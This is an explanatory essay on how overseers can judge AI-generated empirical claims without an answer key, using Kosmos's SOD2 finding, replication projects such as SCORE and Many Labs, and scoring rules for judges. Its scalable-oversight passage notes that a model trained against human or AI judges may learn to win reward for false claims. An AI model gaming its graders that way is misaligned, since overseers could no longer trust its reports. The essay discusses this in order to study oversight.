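# Overseeing AI scientific claims in fields where no ground truth can be checked

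## Judging an empirical claim without an answer key

An empirical claim is a statement about the world that rests on data, such as "this drug lowers blood pressure". AI systems now produce empirical claims in biology, medicine and social science. Some of them are AI scientist systems, which are sets of AI agents that form hypotheses, run analyses or experiments and write up the results. An overseer is the person or institution responsible for deciding whether to believe a claim, act on it or reward the system for it. In mathematics and programming, an overseer can often check an output against ground truth (an answer known to be right) or use a mechanical test instead. In the empirical sciences, neither is usually available. Most of the evidence on how well people and machines judge empirical claims comes from researchers who repeated published studies and checked who had predicted the results,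 or who planted errors in papers and counted how many the reviewers found.

A claim about heart disease illustrates the difficulty. Kosmos, an AI scientist system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research objective, works for up to 12 hours and returns written reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe a run whose objective was to find proteins that cause or prevent myocardial fibrosis, a scarring of the heart muscle that contributes to heart failure. The system reported that high blood levels of the protein SOD2 may reduce fibrosis in humans. It used Mendelian randomisation, a method based on gene variants that raise some people's level of a protein. People inherit these variants by chance at conception, so diet or illness later in life cannot explain who has them. If people with the SOD2-raising variants also have healthier heart scans,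 the protein is a candidate cause.

Some of the evidence is reassuring. Human analysts who worked on the same data also ranked SOD2 first, with an effect of −0.258 against Kosmos's −0.231 (the minus sign means that more protein goes with less sign of fibrosis). Each analysis flagged 32 proteins, and 31 were the same. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) add in *Kosmos*, the company's launch announcement, that earlier work in mice had already linked SOD2 to fibrosis. Other evidence is weaker. Technical errors stopped Kosmos's check on whether a single gene variant drives both the protein level and the scan result. Kosmos switched to a different method without fixing the check, though that method and the human analysts' own check both supported a shared variant. The molecular mechanism Kosmos proposed depends on a binding site that current prediction databases do not list. Laboratory tests were still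 under way when the report came out.

The agreement between Kosmos and the human analysts is good evidence that Kosmos did the main calculation correctly. But both analyses used the same data and method, so a flaw in either the data or the method would affect both. If the gene variant affects the heart by some route other than the SOD2 protein, both analyses are wrong. The overseer also can't easily check the rest of the work by hand, because an average Kosmos run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers, which the developers estimate at about four months of expert work.

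### Why proofs and programs are easier to check

If the system had instead returned a mathematical proof written in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks each step, the overseer would run the checker. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of discovery through AI, sets the false-positive rate of such a check at zero, because a wrong proof of the stated theorem does not pass. The check does not establish whether the stated theorem is the one somebody wanted proved. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a system for competition problems that uses a Lean-based tool to determine whether the proof holds and a separate reviewing agent to look for misread problems.

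Tests for a program are weaker than a proof, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an untried input. But tests are quick and give a clear result. Cao and Yang (2026) observe in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that AI discovery has advanced fastest in fields with such checks, because a system can generate many candidates, score them and build on the best.

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that the success of coding agents does not carry over to empirical science. When a coding agent writes a faulty program, the tests fail and the agent repairs or discards it, so each round leaves fewer wrong programs. An agent that analyses data can also iterate quickly, trying other ways to clean the data, other models and other statistical tests. But the data stay the same, and nothing in this process exposes an explanation that fits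 them but is false. More rounds only produce more analyses that support various explanations. In their view, someone can rule out explanations only by running a new experiment for which rival explanations predict different results.

Fa and Culjak tried this on a small scale. They gave two agents the same US health survey data from 2017–2018 and told both to make only choices that an epidemiologist could defend. They told Agent A to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and Agent B to find no such link. Agent A reported a small association with a p-value of 0.0006, which most journals would treat as strong evidence, and Agent B reported none, with a p-value of 0.855.

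Because each agent was told what to find, the experiment shows how much room the data leave for different conclusions, not what an agent without such instructions would report. The general argument also seems slightly too strong. Existing data can refute a claim that predicts something about records nobody used in forming it. Fa and Culjak themselves cite POPPER, an AI system that runs sequences of such tests and performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians at validating hypotheses. They answer that POPPER works on fixed databases and cannot make a measurement that no database holds. That seems right, and it applies to SOD2, because no further analysis of the same genetic data will establish whether giving people the protein protects their hearts.

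*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways of checking a claim, with formal provers such as Lean at the top, executable tests and physical experiments below, and human judgement and a model's own opinion near the bottom. The paper examines 24 AI research systems, most of them in computing, where checks ought to be comparatively easy. It finds that none of the systems built on language models demonstrated an externally validated check inside its working loop.

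### Four reasons the answer is missing

Cost, noise, context and interpretation each keep the overseer from an answer, and they differ in how far more money would help.

Often a good check exists but takes too long or costs too much. A biological hypothesis may need months of experiments, and a drug candidate years of trials. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a case where the check was run. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis. In assays with live human liver cells, two of the three drugs picked by the company's Co-Scientist system blocked fibrosis, while neither of the two he picked showed any benefit. Many hypotheses wait a long time for such a test. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026) reports on a survey of 637 scientists, in which 44% said that their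 main bottleneck had moved downstream, towards stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. (The survey recruited through online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented.) More laboratories, staff and robots would solve most of this problem, but some delay would remain because cells need time to grow and a trial that measures ten-year survival can't be shortened.

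Noise is harder to reduce by spending more money. The same experiment run twice gives different numbers, and a laboratory test of new molecules will miss some that work and pass some that do not. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting feedback as "sparse, delayed, and noisy", with each test only partly informative. Money can buy larger samples, but halving random error takes four times as many observations, and systematic error remains however large the sample. The SOD2 analyses, for example, measured fibrosis through native T1, a property of heart tissue recorded by magnetic resonance imaging. T1 rises with scarring, but also with oedema, a build-up of fluid. More scans of the same kind would not separate the two, though a different instrument might.

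An effect can also be real in one setting and absent in another. Scientific claims nearly always cover more conditions than the study behind them tested, and *Position* (2026), a paper on AI scientists that defend general claims their own data contradict, points out that there is no held-out dataset for checking whether a claim holds in those other conditions. In the SOD2 case, the genetic evidence concerns people who have had slightly more of the protein since conception. It doesn't show whether a drug that raises the protein in a sixty-year-old with a damaged heart would do any good. A funder can pay for trials across more countries, age groups and doses, which helps a great deal, but some settings will remain untested, often including the overseer's own.

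Finally, many claims are interpretations that no single experiment settles. "People with this variant have lower T1" is close to an observation. "SOD2 protects the heart by changing blood pressure" is an explanation, and other explanations predict the same observation. Running a physical experiment does not always end the argument. Ding and colleagues recall that after A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds, other scientists questioned whether it had identified its products correctly. Money can fund experiments that rule out particular explanations, but people still have to agree on what would count as an answer. They do not always agree even about whether a repeated study confirmed the original. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, scored one set of repeated studies by thirteen methods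 and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

Kosmos also did worst at interpretation. Mitchener and colleagues had scientists mark 102 statements from three of its reports as supported or refuted. The scientists marked as supported 85.5% of the statements about data analysis and 82.1% of those about the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined the two into a conclusion. An overseer would act on the conclusions. Three reports are a small sample, however, and "supported" meant only that a scientist could reproduce the statement or find backing for it in print.

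### Reproducibility, robustness and replicability

Scientists can test a published finding by repeating it in several ways, and for years they used the same terms for different kinds of repetition. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) sets out definitions that are becoming more widely used, and the vitamin D example fits all of them.

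Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data and the same analysis. Agent A's result is reproducible if another researcher runs Agent A's code on the same survey file and again finds that depression scores fall by 0.045 points for each additional 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D. A failure usually points to a coding error, missing data or a poor description of the method.

A result is robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data give a consistent result. Agent B changed choices such as which people to include and which other factors to adjust for, and the association vanished. Agent A's result can therefore be reproducible without being robust.

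Replicability means getting a consistent result when asking the same question of new data, such as a later wave of the survey or a survey in another country. The human re-analysis of SOD2 used the same data and much the same method, which makes it close to a reproduction, not a replication.

Passing one of these checks is weak evidence that a claim will pass the others. The Center for Open Science ran a programme called SCORE that applied all three to claims from the social and behavioural sciences, and it reports that the three measures were only modestly correlated. About half of the claims it tested on new data replicated. A claim can also pass all three checks and still be false, because a biased measure will give the same wrong answer in every new sample.

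### Significance, effect size, power and base rate

Statistical significance is a rule for deciding when a result is too large to put down to chance. Researchers calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as theirs if there were no real effect, and by convention call the result significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the claim is false. It also loses its meaning if someone runs many tests and reports only the best result. Both analyses in the SOD2 study lowered the threshold to 0.0000352, which corresponds to 0.05 divided by about 1,420 tests. Without that correction, testing 1,420 proteins with no effect would yield around 71 "significant" findings.

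Effect size is how large the measured difference or association is. Agent A's result was highly significant, but the effect was only 0.045 points on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. With enough data, almost any trivial difference becomes significant, which is one way a system like Kosmos can produce what Rodriques and Hinks call "statistically significant yet scientifically irrelevant findings".

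Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Low power explains a good part of the vitamin D conflict. On the same scale as Agent A's estimate of −0.045 points, Agent B's was +0.005, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes Agent A's estimate. Judging from the width of that interval, Agent B's analysis had a little over a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as small as Agent A's. By comparison, the replications by Tyner and colleagues had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect. The two agents' results therefore conflict less than Fa and Culjak suggest, and an overseer would be wrong to read "no significant association" as "no association".

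The base rate is the share of claims in a pool that are true, or that would replicate, before anyone examines them individually. The lower it is, the larger the share of significant findings that are false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with 80% power and the usual 5% significance threshold. They can expect 80 significant results from the true hypotheses and 45 from the 900 false ones, so 36% of their significant findings are false. If 500 of the hypotheses had been true, the figure would be about 6%. An AI system that can easily propose hypotheses in bulk could raise or lower the base rate, depending on how well it chooses them.

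### How to score a judge

A judge here is any person, panel, betting market or AI model that rates a claim for the overseer. CAS, a chemistry information service, notes that the standard measures of accuracy assume a definitive correct answer to compare with. Researchers who study judges of empirical claims instead check whether the judge predicted the outcome of a replication. A high score then shows skill at predicting replications, which is related to skill at recognizing true claims but not identical to it, since a true claim can fail to replicate by bad luck.

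Take a judge who gives five claims a probability of replicating, after which a laboratory tries to replicate all five.

| Claim | Judge's probability | Replicated? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | yes (1) | 0.04 |
| B | 0.8 | yes (1) | 0.04 |
| C | 0.8 | no (0) | 0.64 |
| D | 0.2 | no (0) | 0.04 |
| E | 0.2 | no (0) | 0.04 |

If the overseer accepts every claim rated above 0.5, she accepts A, B and C. Sensitivity is the share of good claims that she accepts, here two out of two. Specificity is the share of bad claims that she rejects, here two out of three. A stricter threshold generally raises specificity and lowers sensitivity, and the right balance depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), for example, sets a proof checker the goal of maximizing specificity while rejecting no more than a small fixed share of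 valid proofs.

AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the judge scores a random replicable claim above a random non-replicable one, with ties counting half. The table contains six such pairs. The judge orders four correctly and ties on two (A with C, and B with C), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. This judge gave three claims an 80% chance of replicating, and two of the three (67%) did. The judge gave two other claims a 20% chance, and neither replicated. The probabilities were therefore somewhat too high in both groups.

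The Brier score is the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes. The gaps in the table add up to 0.80, which gives a Brier score of 0.16. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. Two claims in five replicated, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability the judge gave each group and the share of that group that replicated: (3 × 0.133² + 2 × 0.2²) / 5 = 0.027. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's replication rate and the base rate: (3 × 0.267² + 2 × 0.4²) / 5 = 0.107. Calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.027 − 0.107 + 0.24 = 0.16, as before.

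Separating calibration from resolution matters because poor calibration and poor resolution have different remedies. A judge who says 40% for every claim is perfectly calibrated on these five but has no resolution. Their Brier score of 0.24 looks respectable, yet they are useless for choosing between claims. The judge in the table has resolution but is poorly calibrated. An overseer with a record of past outcomes could learn to read this judge's "80%" as 67% and "20%" as 0%, which would cut the Brier score to 0.13 without any new insight into the claims, though in practice five claims are far too few to learn this from. Such relabelling cannot add resolution, which requires a judge who knows more or examines the claims more closely.

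### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the study of methods for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not have produced or cannot fully check alone. The supervisor may have a second AI system criticise the first, break a long report into pieces that a person can check, or check a sample of the work.

The need is greatest in training. A scientist who reads a Kosmos report can pick two promising claims for the laboratory and ignore the rest. A developer who trains a model by reinforcement learning has it produce a very large number of outputs, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores are needed within minutes or hours, long before any replication could be finished. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three conditions for the source of these scores: it must be sound, so that its verdicts track the truth; checking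 an output must take much less work than producing it; and it must be robust, so that a model trained against it cannot learn to win reward for false claims. Proof checkers and program execution meet all three conditions, the paper argues, while human raters and AI judges stop being robust once the training pressure is strong enough. If developers respond by training only on outputs they can check, the model gets no direct practice at claims like the one about SOD2.

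## Replication projects: how often published findings recur

The closest thing to an answer key for empirical claims is a large set of published studies that other researchers have repeated. The largest such set comes from the SCORE programme (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which DARPA, the US defence research agency, started in 2019. According to The New York Times (2026), Adam Russell, the DARPA manager behind it, envisioned a kind of credit score for science that policymakers could use to decide whether to rely on a finding. Testing such a score requires replication results for many findings, so the programme had to repeat published studies.

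SCORE grew to 865 researchers, who took claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Some of its teams collected forecasts from people and machines, and the replication study by Tyner and colleagues provided the outcomes used to score those forecasts.

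### How SCORE repeated the studies

Tyner and colleagues drew the 3,900 papers at random, balancing them by journal and year, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Every claim had to be a positive result, meaning an effect or association that the original authors reported finding, usually with p below 0.05. It also had to rest on quantitative data about people or groups, such as families or firms. Selection from the eligible papers was not random, because it depended on whether the organisers could find research teams with the expertise and means to repeat each study. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164. Some papers contributed several claims, so the study covers 274 claims.

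Each team wrote out its methods and analysis in advance, using the original materials where it could get them. An independent editor sent the plan to reviewers, including at least one original author if any agreed to take part. The reviewers looked for a good-faith test of the original claim, which is not always an exact copy of the original study. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, depending on which feature of Obama mattered to the claim. Once the reviewers approved a plan, the team registered it publicly so that it could not quietly change the analysis after seeing the data. The teams collected new data for 98 papers and found existing data that the original authors had not used for the other 66.

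### What the replications found

By the most common standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, 49.3% of the papers replicated (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%). This figure weights every paper equally, regardless of how many of its claims the teams tested. If each claim is counted separately, the rate is 55.1%. The replication found no significant effect in another 40.4% of papers and a significant effect in the opposite direction in 9.7%.

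If an effect is zero, a replication will be significant in the wrong direction 2.5% of the time by chance, and less often if the effect is real and in the claimed direction. The 9.7% rate is too high for chance alone to explain. It suggests that some effects reverse between settings, or that the original study or the replication had a problem other than sampling error.

Tyner and colleagues also found that effects were smaller in the replication than in the original study for four papers out of five. They converted as many results as they could to a correlation coefficient, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. The median r fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The square of r gives the share of the variation in one variable that the other accounts for, so at the median this share fell from about 6% to about 1%.

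Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but only 13 of the papers were in education, and chance could easily produce differences this large between fields. An overseer therefore learns very little about whether a claim will replicate from knowing that it comes from economics and not psychology.

### Earlier projects, and newer ones in biomedicine

Smaller projects had already pointed to a replication rate of about half or less. The best known, from 2015, repeated 100 psychology studies. According to *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects*, 97% of the original studies had reported a significant result, but only 36% of the replications found one in the same direction. A much smaller project in experimental economics repeated 18 studies, and 61% replicated. Cancer biologists then repeated 50 experiments on animals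 and human cells, and fewer than half of the results held up, according to The New York Times.

Some results from laboratory biology are worse. *How to build reproducibility into scientific publishing* (Szabo, 2026) cites failure rates of 80% or more in large preclinical projects, though the cancer project did better. The newest large result comes from the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which set out to test the research of one country instead of one field (eLife, *Reproducibility*). Its organisers selected published experiments that used one of three common methods: a dye test of whether cells are alive, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. They assigned each experiment to three laboratories and withheld the original paper and its result, so that no laboratory knew what result to expect.

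The laboratories completed 143 of 180 planned replications. A committee that could not see the results excluded 53, for reasons such as departures from the protocol and samples that were too small, leaving 90 replications of 45 experiments. When the organisers pooled the replications of each experiment, 9 of the 45 (20%) showed a significant effect in the original direction. The median difference between treated and untreated groups fell from 80% in the original experiments to 8% in the replications.

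Measurements varied more in the replications than in the originals, so many replications had less statistical power than the organisers had planned. This made the 20% rate lower than it would otherwise have been, but the rate was still only 26% among experiments with adequate power.

### Why the rate depends on the criterion

These percentages all depend on what counts as success. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* gives a headline rate of 28%, but the same project's organisers report in *Reflections on Conducting a Large Replication Project in Sports and Exercise Science* that 56% of the replications matched the original on statistical significance alone. The thirteen criteria that Tyner and colleagues applied to SCORE's replications gave an even wider range of rates.

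Suppose, for example, that an original study with 206 participants found r = 0.25, the median values for SCORE's original studies. The table applies three of the thirteen criteria to three possible replications.

| Replication | Significant in the same direction? | Original r inside the replication's 95% interval? | Both studies pooled: significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.10, 545 participants | yes (p = 0.02) | no (0.02 to 0.18) | yes |
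| r = 0.06, 545 participants | no (p = 0.16) | no (−0.02 to 0.14) | yes |
| r = 0.10, 100 participants | no (p = 0.32) | yes (−0.10 to 0.29) | yes |

Under the significance criterion, which gave 49.3% in SCORE, a replication passes if it shows a statistically significant effect in the claimed direction on its own. The criterion ignores effect size, so the replication in the top row passes with an effect less than half as large as the original. The replication in the bottom row found the same effect but fails only because it had fewer participants.

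The interval criterion gave the lowest rate, 28.6%. A replication meets it if the original estimate is among the values compatible with the replication's results. Large, precise replications often fail because original estimates tend to be too high. Small ones can pass because they rule out few values, as in the bottom row. A replication that found a much stronger effect than the original would also fail.

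Pooling gave the highest rate, 74.8%. Here the researchers average the two studies, giving more weight to the larger one, and test whether the combined result is significant. But only significant originals were selected, which makes a significant average much more likely. With the numbers above, a 545-participant replication would pass with an r of just 0.003. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás calculate in *Evaluation of replication success* (2026) that if there is no effect and the original was significant by luck, the pooled test will still be significant up to 73% of the time.

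Some of the spread arises because the thirteen rates are based on somewhat different sets of papers, since several criteria need statistics that not every study provides.

No single criterion for replication is correct, because people need replications for different purposes. Someone choosing between two treatments needs to know how large the effects are, while a scientist with a promising lead may only need to know that there is something to pursue. Most people seem to mean statistical significance. When SCORE's researchers judged for themselves whether findings had replicated, their verdicts had a correlation of 0.98 with the significance criterion. Still, an overseer who reads that a judge "predicts replication" should find out which criterion the researchers used, though they may not have stated it clearly. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* covers 49 large projects,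 only 23 of which clearly defined reproducibility.

### A replication is a noisy label

Even with an agreed criterion, a replication can give the wrong label (the answer researchers use to grade a judge). Statistical power largely determines how often this happens.

Fisher's transformation turns a correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is nearly equal to r when r is small. The standard error of z (its typical sampling error) is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of participants. A result is significant when z is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

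Suppose that a team believes an original finding of r = 0.25 and recruits 164 participants to repeat it. If the true effect is 0.25, Fisher's z is 0.255. Its standard error is 1/√161, or 0.079, so the true effect is 3.24 standard errors from zero. The team's estimate will usually fall within one or two standard errors of that value, and it will exceed the significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors about 90% of the time. The study therefore has 90% power, which most researchers would call good.

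Now suppose the true effect is 0.10, smaller than the original estimate. The expected result is then 1.27 standard errors from zero, so the team's estimate will exceed 1.96 standard errors about 25% of the time. The other 75% of the time, the team will report that a real effect failed to replicate. To restore 90% power, the team would need about 1,050 participants.

SCORE's replications had more than 164 participants, with a median of 545. The 99.6% median power mentioned earlier was for detecting the originally reported effect. With 545 participants, the power to detect r = 0.10, the median effect found in the replications, is about 65%.

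Wrong labels limit how well any judge can score. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, half describe a real effect of r = 0.10 and half describe an effect that does not exist. A perfect judge predicts that the first 500 will replicate and the other 500 will not. With 545 participants per replication, about 323 of the real effects replicate and 177 do not, while 12 or 13 of the nonexistent effects appear to replicate by chance. The perfect judge is therefore marked wrong on about 190 claims and scores 81%.

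| Participants per replication | Power for r = 0.10 | Perfect judge: correct predictions | Judge who rejects everything: correct predictions | Perfect judge: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | 25% | 61% | 86% | 0.74 |
| 545 | 65% | 81% | 66% | 0.85 |
| 1,050 | 90% | 94% | 54% | 0.94 |

With 164 participants, a judge who rejects every claim without reading it scores 86%, while a judge who knows the truth scores 61%. The judge who knows the truth does score higher on AUC, but reaches only 0.74, against 0.5 for the judge who rejects everything.

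In the row for 545 participants, 96% of the claims that replicated describe real effects, as do 27% of the claims that failed to replicate. A success is therefore strong evidence here that the effect exists, but a failure leaves a fair amount of doubt about whether it does.

These figures depend on the assumptions, and the true ceiling for SCORE is unknown. Real effects differ in size, and teams will detect the large ones nearly every time, which raises the ceiling. But when a false claim replicates because both studies share a faulty measure, a judge who spots the fault and correctly rejects the claim loses marks, which lowers the ceiling.

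Van Aert and colleagues similarly conclude, from a more thorough analysis, that one original study and one replication often do not contain enough information to decide whether a finding replicated. They worked out how several of SCORE's criteria behave at the sample sizes of SCORE's studies, for true effects of various sizes. For a true effect of r = 0.10, the significance criterion worked well only with at least 2,231 participants, and about three-quarters of SCORE's replications had fewer.

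### Weak originals or poor replications?

After a replication fails, researchers usually argue about whether it was a fair test. The answer matters to an overseer because a failure caused by mistakes in the replication is not evidence about the original claim.

The first reason to doubt the original studies is publication bias. Tyner and colleagues went through every result in 200 of the papers and estimated that 89.6% were statistically significant, which is consistent with a long-documented bias towards publishing positive results. This bias exaggerates published effects even when every researcher is honest. In a study with 206 participants, a correlation is significant only if r is at least 0.137. If the true effect is 0.10, every significant result from a study of that size overstates it by more than a third. Careful replications will then find smaller effects, as SCORE's did.

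The Brazilian project allows a more direct comparison, because most of its experiments were replicated more than once. The replications differed more from the original than from each other, by a median ratio of 1.21. Differences between laboratories alone would not be expected to produce this pattern, which suggests something particular to the published results, such as selective reporting. The difference is modest, though, and the replications also varied a good deal among themselves.

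Some failures may also reflect problems with the replications. The Brazilian laboratories departed from their registered protocols in 95% of replications, most often because of the experiment itself, such as when cells would not grow under the published conditions. They mostly had a single attempt, whereas a laboratory that wants to build on a finding will usually adjust the procedure until it works. Szabo attributes the high failure rates partly to incomplete descriptions of the methods in the original papers. But poor execution does not seem to explain the low Brazilian rate, because the replications that the committee excluded succeeded about as often as the ones it kept.

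A competent replication can also test the wrong thing if the setting has changed. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* tested 35 hypotheses, most of them from American studies. In the United States 56% replicated, compared with 50% in France, 45% in Switzerland and 41% in India. We would expect this pattern if some findings hold only close to their original setting, though the gap between the United States and India is only about five hypotheses. A change of setting is a weaker explanation for the 44% that failed in the United States.

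SCORE offers an indirect test of the "clumsy replicator" explanation, because a team that analyses existing data has no experiment to botch. If botched experiments caused most failures, replications with existing data should have succeeded much more often than those with new data, but the success rates were 51.4% and 47.8% respectively. Effect sizes did shrink less with existing data, where the median r fell from 0.13 to 0.10, than with new data, where it fell from 0.28 to 0.11. But the original effects were smaller in the existing-data group and had less room to shrink, so it is hard to conclude much from this comparison either way.

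Exaggerated originals probably account for more of the overall shrinkage than poor replications do. Van Aert and colleagues combined each SCORE original with its replication, using a method that corrects for the selection of significant originals. The average combined effect was r = 0.19, compared with 0.30 in the originals and 0.15 in the replications, and the combined effect was significantly different from zero in 72.9% of the pairs. Many of the claims that "failed" may therefore describe a real but smaller effect, so the results do not show that half of the claims are false. However, the method assumes that both studies measured the same true effect, which someone who blames a change of setting would deny.

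When a single replication fails, the available evidence usually can't show whether the original team or the replicators were at fault. An overseer may not always need to know, because a finding that appears only in the original laboratory, using details the paper leaves out, is of limited use to anyone who has to apply it elsewhere, even if it is true.

### Which claims the projects tested

SCORE tested only positive results, so some decline in effect size was inevitable. Results inflated by luck are more likely to pass the significance threshold, and the luck does not carry over to the next study. For the same reason, SCORE provides no evidence about claims that an effect is absent, which AI systems will produce in large numbers. Agent B's report of no link between vitamin D and depression is one example.

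The teams also repeated only the studies they could afford. They started on 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers. Psychology made up 24.6% of the eligible papers but 35.4% of the completed ones, while political science fell from 14.1% to 9.1%. Tyner and colleagues say that costly studies could plausibly be more replicable than cheap ones, less so, or about the same. The Brazilian organisers left out any experiment that would cost more than about $1,300 per replication. As a result, the claims that are most expensive to check have the least replication evidence, and they are also the ones for which an overseer is most likely to have to rely on a judge.

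SCORE's papers had also passed peer review at relatively prominent journals. Claims from an AI scientist system have passed no such filter, so there is no good reason to assume that about half of them would replicate. A wrong base rate would mislead even a well-calibrated judge. In a pool where half of all claims replicate, such a judge's rating of 70% means a 70% chance of replication. In a pool where only one claim in ten replicates, the same rating, based on equally informative evidence, would mean a chance of about 21%.

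## The same question in many laboratories and many analysts' hands

When a laboratory repeats a study and doesn't find the original effect, the cause may be chance, a change of setting or a mistake, and two results are too few to tell which. Researchers have therefore run two kinds of larger project. In a many-labs study, dozens of teams run the same experiment on different people, and the spread of their results shows how much the effect varies from place to place. In a many-analyst study, dozens of teams analyze the same data to answer the same question, so any differences in their results come from how they analyzed it. Most claims that reach an overseer rest on one sample and one analysis. These projects are the best available guide to how much a second sample or analyst would have changed the result.

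### One protocol at dozens of sites

In the first Many Labs project, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) tested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American. Everyone took the tests through the same website, in a laboratory or at home, with translations where necessary, so the procedure hardly differed between sites. Ten of the 13 effects replicated in the pooled data. Two did not. A glimpse of the American flag did not make people more conservative, and a faint picture of money did not make them more supportive of the existing social system.

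The remaining effect was that people who imagine meeting a Muslim stranger become more willing to meet Muslims. The pooled result was slightly above zero, but only 4 of the 36 samples showed a significant effect in the expected direction, and one showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Someone who saw the results from only one sample would most likely have concluded that there was no effect.

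*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a later, larger project, repeated 28 findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, giving each test to about half of the samples. Fifteen of the 28 findings (54%) replicated by the usual significance criterion. The median effect, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two groups' averages, in standard deviations), fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15.

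Fourteen of the effects passed even a much stricter threshold, and it is hard to doubt that they exist in some form, since most of the tests had around 7,000 participants. For eight of them, at least 89% of the individual samples gave a significant result. For the other six, only 11% to 46% did. Most single-site replications of those six would have been recorded as failures because the sites had too few participants, typically a little over 100 each, even though the effects are real and the sites did nothing wrong.

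Klein and colleagues also found that the particular effect being tested accounted for about 78% of the variation in results, and the particular sample for 0.4%. The first Many Labs project had found almost the same split. This is encouraging for anyone who has to judge claims from a written report, because it suggests that knowing the claim helps predict the result far more than knowing which laboratory tested it. However, the 0.4% figure picks up only samples that give larger effects across the board, so it would miss a sample in which one effect is unusually strong and another unusually weak.

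### What an average says about the next site

To look for that kind of variation, researchers take one effect at a time and fit a random-effects model, which splits each site's result into three parts:

site's estimate = average effect + site deviation + sampling error

The site deviation is how far the true effect at that site differs from the average. Its standard deviation across sites, written τ (tau), is the usual measure of heterogeneity. The sampling error is the chance variation from who happened to take part. Nobody can observe the two separately at a single site, but the number of participants determines how large the sampling errors should typically be. If the sites' estimates scatter more widely than sampling error alone would produce, the excess counts in the model as real differences between sites.

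In *Many Labs 2*, the effect with the most heterogeneity concerned whether people associate the north of a city with wealth. The average correlation was r = 0.195 across 64 samples of about 100 people each. Sampling error alone would give the estimates a standard deviation of about 0.10. *Many Labs 2* reports τ, its measure of heterogeneity, as 0.24 (apparently on the correlation scale, since its other heterogeneity figures fit that reading). The standard deviation of the estimates must therefore have been about √(0.24² + 0.10²) = 0.26.

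The average itself is well established. Its standard error is 0.26/√64, or about 0.03, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.26. But an overseer who wants to apply the finding in a particular city needs a prediction interval, the range likely to contain the true effect at the next site. It has to allow for the site's own deviation as well as for uncertainty about the average:

0.195 ± 2 × √(0.24² + 0.03²) = −0.29 to 0.68

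If site deviations follow a bell curve, the true association is reversed at about one site in five. A plausible reason is that where the wealthy live varies from place to place, which is presumably why the original researchers had found opposite effects in the United States and Hong Kong.

Another effect in the project had the same average Cohen's d. It is a framing effect, in which the way a choice is presented changes what people decide.

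| | Framing a choice | North and wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Average Cohen's d | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average correlation | 0.21 | 0.195 |
| Samples | 55 | 64 |
| τ | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 0.19 to 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.26 |
| 95% prediction interval for the next site | 0.19 to 0.23 | −0.29 to 0.68 |

Reporting only the averages would make these two findings look equally safe to apply elsewhere. The zero in the framing column is an estimate, and the project's confidence limits for heterogeneity would allow a τ of up to about 0.07. Even at that value, the whole prediction interval would be positive, from roughly 0.08 to 0.34.

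Most of the 28 effects resembled framing in this respect. Nineteen had a τ near zero, eight were near 0.10, and only the north-and-wealth effect was above 0.20. We should be a little careful with this result, because about half of the 28 effects were close to zero everywhere, and an effect that doesn't exist can't vary between samples. Among the 14 effects that clearly replicated, nine varied between samples by more than chance would explain.

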